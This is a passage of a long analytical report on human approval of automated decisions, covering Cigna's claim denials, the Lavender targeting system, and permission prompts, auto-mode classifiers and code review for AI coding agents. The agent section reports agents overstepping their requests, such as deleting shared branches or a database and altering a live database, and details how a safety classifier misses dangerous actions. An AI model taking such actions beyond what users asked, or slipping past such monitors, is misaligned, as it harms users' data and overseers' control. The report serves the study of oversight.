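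Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician or other competent professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must also draw on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, as Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains. A tool that compares two codes would probably have trouble meeting the second requirement. The first requirement changes less, since California already required a professional to make the denial and Cigna says one did. Much will depend on whether other courts agree that a doctor who only clicks to sign a denial has not made the decision.

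The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill. Its members have an interest in getting paid as well as in protecting patients. That does not make the law wrong, but more review costs money. Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care cheaply, and Cigna says the savings go to employers and other clients. If reading each file costs more than the test, insurers may go back to paying for some tests that patients don't need.

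### How the case differs from Lavender

Mistakes were easier to find in PxDx than in Lavender because PxDx applied fixed rules, whereas Lavender reportedly gave people a score learned from data. Under PxDx, two bills with the same codes got the same result, and anyone with the list could see why. Reading 100 denials for each of the 50 or so procedures, at five minutes each, would take about 420 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for every denial. The results would stay useful until Cigna changed the list or doctors changed how they coded their bills. But a sample of Lavender's nominations was out of date as soon as the army lowered the threshold.

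Cigna could still flag more claims for denial whenever it liked. Adding the nerve test to the list worked much like lowering a threshold, since thousands of claims that had been acceptable the year before now went to a doctor for denial. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The scorecard was a milder form of pressure than superiors shouting for targets, but it too counted signatures rather than correct decisions.

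Cigna's review speed is better documented than Lavender's. The 1.2-second figure for Cigna comes from company records covering hundreds of thousands of cases, while the 20-second figure for Lavender is one anonymous officer's description of his own work. Neither figure alone shows how many decisions were wrong.

Wrongly refusing a claim also did far less harm than wrongly marking a man as a militant. The refusal usually left someone with a bill of a few hundred dollars, which Cigna could pay later, as it did for van Terheyden. A man whom the army wrongly marked received no notice of the decision, and nobody could reverse it after the strike. A quick first decision followed by an appeal is therefore far easier to defend in insurance than in war, provided that people know they can appeal and that the appeal costs them less than the bill.

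## Permission prompts and code review for AI agents

A programmer can undo many of the mistakes an AI coding agent makes, just as an insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly refused. A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files, run commands and search the web. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model acts one step at a time, using each result to choose the next action, until it has finished or needs help.

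A person usually has to approve this work at two points. While the agent is working, the developer uses a *permission prompt* to allow or refuse a particular action. Afterwards, the developer submits the result as a *pull request*, a proposal to add the changes to the team's shared code. A colleague reviews the request, and the team then merges or rejects it.

### One task through both checks

Claude Code, a widely used agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent that works this way to find out why some invoices have the wrong date. The agent reads the relevant files, then asks to rewrite a few lines and run the shop's automated tests, and she approves both. The tests fail because an old test database is in the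 way, so the agent asks for permission to delete it. If the command names the wrong database, this prompt is her last chance to stop the deletion, which happens as soon as she approves it.

The tests now pass, and she opens a pull request. Her colleague reads the changed lines and notices that the new code also shifts the dates on delivery notes. He can ask for a correction before the mistake reaches any customer. But a pull request contains only the changes to the code, so he cannot see that the agent deleted a database, and even a careful review can't save it.

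The two approvers also have different evidence. A prompt often shows only the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told them too little (some reports fit both descriptions). One prompt asked permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets any code in the script run. A developer can't tell from that prompt what the script does, however long she studies it, much as B. could not tell from a voice whether a man was a militant, but unlike B. she can open the file and check.

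A code change may have effects outside the code a reviewer is reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how "everyone views mail like 99% of the time". His team realised this only after merging the fix.

### What approval rates show

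Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 percent. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these rules allowed almost anything.

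These figures resemble those for Cigna's doctors, but careful users would also approve nearly everything, because most of an agent's actions are harmless. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, of which ten are dangerous, and that they refuse 290 harmless actions because they want something done differently. If they catch all ten dangerous commands, they approve 97.0 percent of the prompts, and if they miss all ten, they approve 97.1 percent. (These figures are invented.)

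Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but people also have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command such as one that lists files. A developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

A better test is to show people a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a setting in which a second AI model decides whether each action may run. Auto mode blocked 89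 percent of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(The figures 137 and 110 follow from the totals that Anthropic published.)

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. In this experiment, adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 percent to only 89.6 percent.

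The result comes from a company that wanted to make auto mode the default, and the conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something, but knowing about the evaluation should have made them more careful. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. One would expect this drop if approving became a habit, but Anthropic does not report whether the testers who saw that many prompts differed from the others in other ways.

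Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these rates don't apply to ordinary ones. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier.

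Developers' accounts of their own habits are more flattering than the experiment's results. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of the responses, 47.7 percent said they read prompts carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 users, of whom only three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

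But the survey also suggests that people ration their attention sensibly. More than three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two-thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer who approves 50 test runs without much thought but stops to check the first deletion will have a high approval rate and may still be overseeing the agent well. However, the experiment suggests that many people who intend to work this way miss the deletion.

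### Code review under a target to double output

The most detailed evidence on code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of the company whose review delays were discussed earlier in this report. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

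It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers estimate that AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, though with considerable uncertainty, since developers chose when and how much to use the tools. They found little sign that people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

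The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

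(The higher peak of 48 percent for commented reviews, mentioned earlier, counts merged requests only.)

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the percentages in the table, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person other than the author had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. This is a rough calculation, since the study's starting periods differ slightly. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

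An approval without comments can also mean either that the reviewer read every line and found nothing to say, or that they didn't read closely. Reviewers whose load had doubled wrote no more comments than before, although the requests were typically longer, so they probably read many of them less closely.

Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a new feature.

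The flat revert rate is good evidence that the company's software did not suddenly get much worse. If human comments had been preventing many obvious failures, losing almost half of that coverage should have produced more reverts, unless the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. The study cannot show whether much of the lost review was unnecessary, the AI reviewers were good substitutes, or the damage had yet to appear.

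A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Revert counts therefore miss a slow leak of customer data that nobody has found, a fault that a developer repairs by writing new code, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Even at a constant rate, failures increase as volume grows. The study estimates that with heavy AI use, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and pull requests by a factor of 1.8. The company measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which showed neither the extra reverts nor the decline in human review.

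### Evidence beyond one company

Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-written code, 42 percent said they more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13 percent said they felt it less often. Nearly half said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 percent less often. "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said. Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week.

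These are memories and impressions, and only 9 percent of the people who received the survey answered it. People struggling with review may have been more likely to respond. Still, the complaints fit the other company's records.

Researchers can measure code review directly in open-source projects, whose code is public. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more review in AI projects from 224 organisations, where about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by another person. The typical gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was about eight percentage points. The two studies cover different projects and count reviews differently, so their figures do not contradict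 each other.

In the second study, the gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. Review was rarest for people who run fleets of agents, at less than 30 percent of their work. But even in early 2024, before these agents were in use, other people had reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' work. Some of the difference therefore comes from who the operators are (for example, senior developers whom colleagues trust), and some from how much their agents now produce.

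The volume of code changes is still growing. In 2025, developers recorded about one billion changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude Code alone produced 2.6 million public changes a week. Inside Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck.

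### Fewer and better-placed prompts

One response is to ask people less often and about things they can judge. Instead of approving 60 commands, a developer might approve a plan before the agent starts. She knows what she asked for, so she can tell whether the agent has misunderstood much more easily from a page of plain language than from a shell command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on one line, the least informative option.

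The disadvantage is that a plan leaves out details, and the harm may be in those details. Anthropic describes an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan with the step "remove old branches" would have looked fine without showing which copies the agent would delete.

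Developers could also write standing rules in advance, such as "never send files outside the company". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the user's request than either reviewing each action individually or using automated review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

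### Automatic approval of low-risk actions

Anthropic has responded by letting software make most of the decisions. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, auto mode sorts actions into three groups. It always allows reading and searching files, because these actions change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the developer can inspect and undo them later. A *classifier*, a model that labels actions as safe or dangerous, checks everything else, including shell commands.

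Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This makes the check more independent, because a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

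The design trades needless interruptions against missed dangerous actions, as any threshold does. A fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions, and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous actions in a separate test. Anthropic added a slower second check of whatever the first stage flagged, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 percent. Per 10,000 harmless actions, that is about 40 needless interruptions instead of 850. The 17 percent comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent (a 95 percent interval calculated here).

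In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The case for auto mode depends on how few people check that carefully. For a developer who has switched all prompts off, a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement.

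Approving actions automatically can also increase the burden on code reviewers. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Those customers may already have differed from others, but if the effect is real, removing the delay caused by permission prompts sends more work to code review, which was already overloaded.

Automated code review has not clearly solved that problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 percent of developers thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, possibly because people with the heaviest loads adopted it first. Developers rated other measures as most helpful, such as having authors check their own work before submitting it and managers treat review as part of the job. Both measures take time away from writing new code.

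### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. In data from Anthropic reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

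This pattern suggests that some users who stop approving actions in advance still pay attention. A developer who sees the agent searching the wrong folder can redirect it at once, without having approved the 20 correct steps before that. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work, compared with 47.7 percent who said they read prompts carefully. But interruptions do not show that users catch dangerous actions, since many are probably about style or a change of mind. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident and more hands-on from the start.

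Monitoring's main weakness is that it comes too late for some actions. An agent can delete a database in less time than it takes to read the command, so monitoring works only where someone can reverse the action or another safeguard delays it. Monitoring also requires people to stay alert for rare problems, which the experiments on weapons and cancer cells suggest they do badly. And it becomes harder when several agents work at once. One interviewee said of the agents his main agent starts, "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

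Some companies run agents unattended overnight and have engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Auto mode has a fallback for such cases. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. The fallback directs human attention to problems the software has already found, so a dangerous action that the classifier mistakes for a safe one will not trigger it.

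### How far the comparison with Lavender holds

Habit is the part of the Lavender case that best applies to AI agents. Developers who see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all harmless, learn that clicking "allow" is almost always right, just as B.'s unit learned that Lavender was usually right.

Volume and output targets carry over to code review more than to permission prompts. The software company counted merged pull requests and B.'s superiors wanted more targets, and neither number falls when a check gets worse. The company responded to the overload by openly letting some changes skip human review and having software examine them instead. The Israeli army, by the officers' account, kept a required human step that could catch little. Researchers could see from the company's records which changes no person had reviewed, whereas a record of the army's 20-second approvals would have shown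 a human check for every name.

A developer facing a permission prompt can also compare the request with what she asked the agent to do. If she wanted an invoice fixed and the agent asks to delete a database, she can recognise the mismatch without investigating. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. B. had not asked for any particular man, so he had nothing to compare the name with. Code reviewers are somewhere in between. They did not give the agent its task, and developers told Newman and colleagues that code authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes.

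Most coding mistakes are also reversible. Teams keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them in minutes, so it makes sense to let an agent edit project files before anyone reviews the changes. Later review doesn't work when an agent could destroy data that has no backup, publish a password online or send a payment to the wrong account. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Actions like these need approval beforehand, as a strike does.

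Feedback is also usually faster in software than in war. When code fails a test, the developer knows within minutes, and users complain when a page breaks. An army that bombs the wrong house may never learn who was inside. But the quick feedback covers only faults that tests or users can detect. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40 percent of developers said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26 percent less often.

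A developer who approves a bad command may lose an afternoon of her own work, which gives her a reason to read it. The 1,053 paid testers did not have that reason, and neither did B., who faced no danger from a wrong approval. The reason also weakens once the code leaves her computer. If she merges a change that exposes customers' medical records, the customers bear most of the harm, and they had no chance to refuse the change. A permission prompt in a hobby project is therefore a poor model for the approval of a strike. A much closer one is a colleague's review of hospital software when 40 other requests are waiting.

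## Legal tests and practical measures for a working check

An air strike cannot be undone, so the laws of war require attackers to check their targets beforehand. Under Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

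Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol. Lawyers widely accept that the duty to verify is customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, but they disagree more about whether the doubt rule is. In a 2006 judgment on the targeted killing of civilians accused of taking part in hostilities, Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities before an attack. It also required an independent investigation afterwards into whether the army had identified the right person.

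### How much checking the laws of war require

Neither rule requires certainty. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military situation. A commander who attacks a civilian by mistake has not necessarily broken the law if he made reasonable use of the information he could get. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the doubt rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed that information.

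No treaty converts this into a percentage, so lawyers can argue about whether a 10 percent chance of error is too much doubt. The practice the officers described has a more basic problem, because an officer who had not opened a man's file could not know whether it contained a reason for doubt, such as a second-hand phone. Even the British reading requires someone to make the assessment first.

A defender of the army could cite the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they sometimes fail. This reasoning helps an army whose analysts check every target and occasionally get one wrong, but much less so if the army knows roughly how many people are on a list by mistake and does not look for them.

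Verification also covers several questions, and an approver can answer one well while ignoring the others. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) divides the use of such systems into three stages. The table applies these stages to the officers' account of junior targets.

| Stage | What someone has to verify | What the officers described |
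|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | That this kind of person is a lawful target | A definition of "Hamas operative" that sometimes took in police and civil defence workers |
| Classification | That this man is such a person | Lavender's score and an average accuracy figure |
| Identification and location | That the man in the house is the one on the list | Phone tracking, and a check that he was male |

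Better technology at the last stage, such as facial recognition, does not repair the first two.

### Whether the reported practice broke the law

In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, the legal researcher Andersin (2025) writes that a proper review requires the people relying on the software to assess how accurate its recommendation is, know which sources produced it and gather other information where necessary. Someone must also decide whether the person meets the legal definition of a target. Checking only that the person is male meets none of these requirements. Andersin argues that if the army worked this way, even occasionally, it raises serious legal concerns.

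She acknowledges that it is unclear how long a review must take. But in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a later post for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, she writes that such a check "cannot, under any circumstances, constitute legal compliance with the principle of distinction", the rule that armies may attack only military targets. She adds that the army acted unlawfully if it chose to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths were foreseeable.

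Article 57 also requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Andersin thinks this duty may oblige the software's developers to seek representative training data. According to a 2021 assessment she cites, the Israeli army lacked data for teaching its software what was *not* a target. She also rejects fixed limits on civilian deaths as a test of proportionality, because whether a number of deaths is excessive depends on the military advantage of the particular strike.

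She goes too far in counting 3,700 people as unlawfully targeted. She states in her article that this figure assumes the army attacked everyone on the list. Nobody has established that it did, and not every mistaken identification is legally a violation.

Woodcock and Rehak make a broader accusation in their June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*. According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, they conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. They describe a process in which everyone in Gaza has a score and everyone above the threshold becomes a target. If so, the procedure itself causes the errors, and officers could not have prevented them just by being more careful. The army disputes this description. If analysts studied each person above the threshold, the score determined only whose file they opened.

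The IDF denies that its rules allowed a 20-second check, and does not defend such a check as lawful. It states that its procedures require feasible precautions and do not permit strikes "on a category basis" without individual assessments. If analysts followed these rules and looked at evidence beyond the software's, they probably met the duty to verify. The two sides therefore disagree much more about what analysts did than about the legal standard. If a court accepted B.'s account, the written procedure could count against the IDF, because it suggests that the IDF considered individual assessments feasible.

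The meaning of "feasible" may also change as armies adopt AI. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock describes "feasible precautions" as an open standard that gets its meaning from how people interpret and apply it. An army might argue that long reviews are not feasible when it has 37,000 names. If that argument were accepted, an army could weaken its own legal duty by lowering the score at which its software flags people, since this would add names to the list.

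### Civilian tests of who really decides

Civilian law has dealt more directly with people who sign off on decisions a machine has already made. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

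The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan. After a bank turned them down, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges wanted to ensure that someone owed the applicant an explanation. Otherwise, SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

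Britain tests the person's contribution instead. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The clocking-in example comes from the ICO's draft guidance on this test.

The European and British tests can give different answers. A manager who investigates every flag and nearly always agrees with excellent software is meaningfully involved, but her results look much like those of a lender who draws strongly on a score. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of what she examined. California's insurance law avoids part of this problem by reserving the medical decision for a licensed professional.

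None of these laws governs Israeli air strikes, but the reasoning in the SCHUFA case also fits Lavender. If officers adopted Lavender's list after checking only that each person was male, the score in effect decided who was treated as a militant, regardless of who signed the approval. The score did not decide this if analysts regularly studied the files of people on the list and rejected some of them as targets.

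### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

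Awareness of the bias is a modest safeguard, and it would not have helped B. find Lavender's mistakes. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act does not limit how many cases one person may approve in a day.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European army's equivalent of Lavender. Most of its rules for high-risk civilian systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

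Italy has added criminal penalties for failing to adopt required human oversight or technical safeguards for high-risk AI. They took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. A prosecutor will still have to show what adequate oversight required in a particular workplace, which is hard if the only record is a signature.

### The UN weapons talks

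Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the government experts' draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow this definition.

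Even the full definition would probably exclude Lavender, because the system does not fire weapons and a person must approve its nominations. An approval that takes 20 seconds still counts as an intervention. The draft has no equivalent of the SCHUFA reasoning, under which a machine's output can count as the decision even when a person acts on it before it takes effect.

According to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". During the talks in 2023, the United States and several allies also proposed that states take measures to reduce automation bias among operators. A political declaration that the United States launched the same year, outside the UN talks, goes further by calling for training people who use or approve the use of military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation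 bias". This would include the users of decision-support systems. The declaration is not legally binding.

According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair told a later meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that changes sought by Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability matters particularly for approval, because an approver who cannot trace a recommendation to its sources has little to examine. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording on control creates no new legal standard and does not require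 constant direct human control.

In November, a review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, reports in the critical account *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about half past three on the last morning, delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

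The conference agreed on a two-year process to produce an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Because the process works by consensus, any state can block a binding result.

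Rules for systems like Lavender are more likely to come from a separate UN discussion of military AI in general, under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch prepared its recommendations for a round of that discussion in June 2026. Until states agree on rules, the quality of the check depends on what each army and company does itself.

### What a refusal rate can show

An organisation can test its own approval step with two numbers. One is *e*, the share of nominations that are wrong, which it can estimate by having independent staff examine a random sample. The other is *r*, the share that approvers refuse. Approvers cannot catch more errors than they refuse, so whenever *r* is smaller than *e*, the share of errors that get through is at least

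1 − *r*/*e*.

Suppose approvers receive 1,000 nominations, of which 10 percent are known to be wrong, and refuse 1 percent. Even if all ten refusals are correct, 90 of the 100 errors pass. Anyone who knows the two rates can calculate this without watching the approvers or knowing which nominations are wrong.

It also holds if the error rate is somewhat uncertain. If the 10 percent came from a sample of 300, the true rate could be as low as about 7 percent. With that error rate and a refusal rate of 1 percent, at least 86 percent of the errors would still pass.

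A high refusal rate does not show that approvers refused the right cases. The table compares perfect refusals with random ones for 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are errors.

| Nominations refused | Errors that pass if refusals are as accurate as possible | Errors that pass if refusals are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 95 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 200 | 0 | 80 |

Approvers who refuse 100 nominations may have caught every error or only ten. At the rates given earlier, the education experts who reviewed an AI's ratings would refuse 134 nominations and still let 56 errors pass. A refusal quota would be a poor remedy because an approver could meet it by rejecting nominations at random.

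As with permission prompts, a low refusal rate proves little when the error rate is unknown. The two rates must also come from the same list, at the same threshold and in the same period. If several people approve each case in turn, the organisation must count refusals at every stage, including files that someone sends back and never approves. It should count only refusals that address the error being measured, not strikes that a commander cancels because of the people nearby. Without a recorded reason for each refusal, the army could not tell the two apart.

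### Planted test cases

An organisation can learn which errors approvers catch by giving them test cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a harmless bag during normal screening. After the screener responds, or fails to, a message reveals the test. Supervisors can then compare results across screeners and shifts.

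Suppose a unit plants 50 errors among its nominations and the approvers catch 20. Their catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 28 to 54 percent. If they also correctly refused 30 real nominations, the real list probably contained about 75 errors (30 divided by 0.4), and the approvers missed about 45. Software engineers have used this method, called *error seeding*, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. It works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

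For targeting, test cases could imitate mistakes that officers have described, such as flagging a man who inherited his militant brother's phone or one who shares a militant's name. Each file would contain enough evidence for an attentive analyst to find the mistake. B.'s check would have missed every such man, so a day of testing would have shown the army that the step did not work, without anyone having to question B.'s diligence.

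A test case must never lead to a strike. Planners should therefore invent the person, give him no real address or phone number, and have the system remove the record as soon as the approver responds. In a database of sites, the test case could be a fictional naval depot that has since become a clinic.

Planted cases can also keep people alert. If only 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, an approver rarely finds an error. Adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong nominations from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. The experiments on rare targets give some reason to expect that approvers would then miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms. Approvers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, so someone has to keep inventing new ones.

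### Matching nominations to review capacity

An organisation can limit nominations to the number its analysts have time to review, instead of cutting review time to fit the number of nominations. The ten analysts in the earlier example can review 240 cases a day at half an hour each, so the cap would be 240. The software passes on the 240 highest-scoring people and releases another case only when an analyst has time to review it. A commander who wants 480 a day has to find ten more analysts, because lowering the threshold no longer produces more approvals.

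Results from planted cases can help set the time allowed for each file. Suppose analysts catch 20 percent of the planted errors in three minutes, 65 percent in half an hour and 68 percent in an hour (these rates are invented). Half an hour is then a sensible standard, and the second half-hour is better spent on another file.

The cap should apply to each analyst as well as to the unit. Otherwise one person could approve 200 names in an afternoon while colleagues review theirs properly. At half an hour per file, nobody should approve more than 24 in a 12-hour day. An analyst could stay under the cap without reading the files, so the planted cases are still necessary.

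When someone lowers the threshold anyway, staff should check a sample of the added nominations before anyone acts on them. Sampling the whole list would hide errors among the new nominations, because the older, stronger ones would raise the average. A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in precision. If 30 of 50 new nominations turn out to be correct, precision among the added people is probably between 46 and 72 percent, clearly below a claimed 90 percent. Checking 50 files at half an hour each takes 25 hours, or about a day for two analysts.

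The people who check the sample can also be swayed by the software's recommendation. To prevent this, whoever prepares the files can remove the scores and mix in people the software did not mark. A checker who labels nearly everyone a militant, including the unmarked people, is using too loose a definition.

### Written reasons from independent evidence

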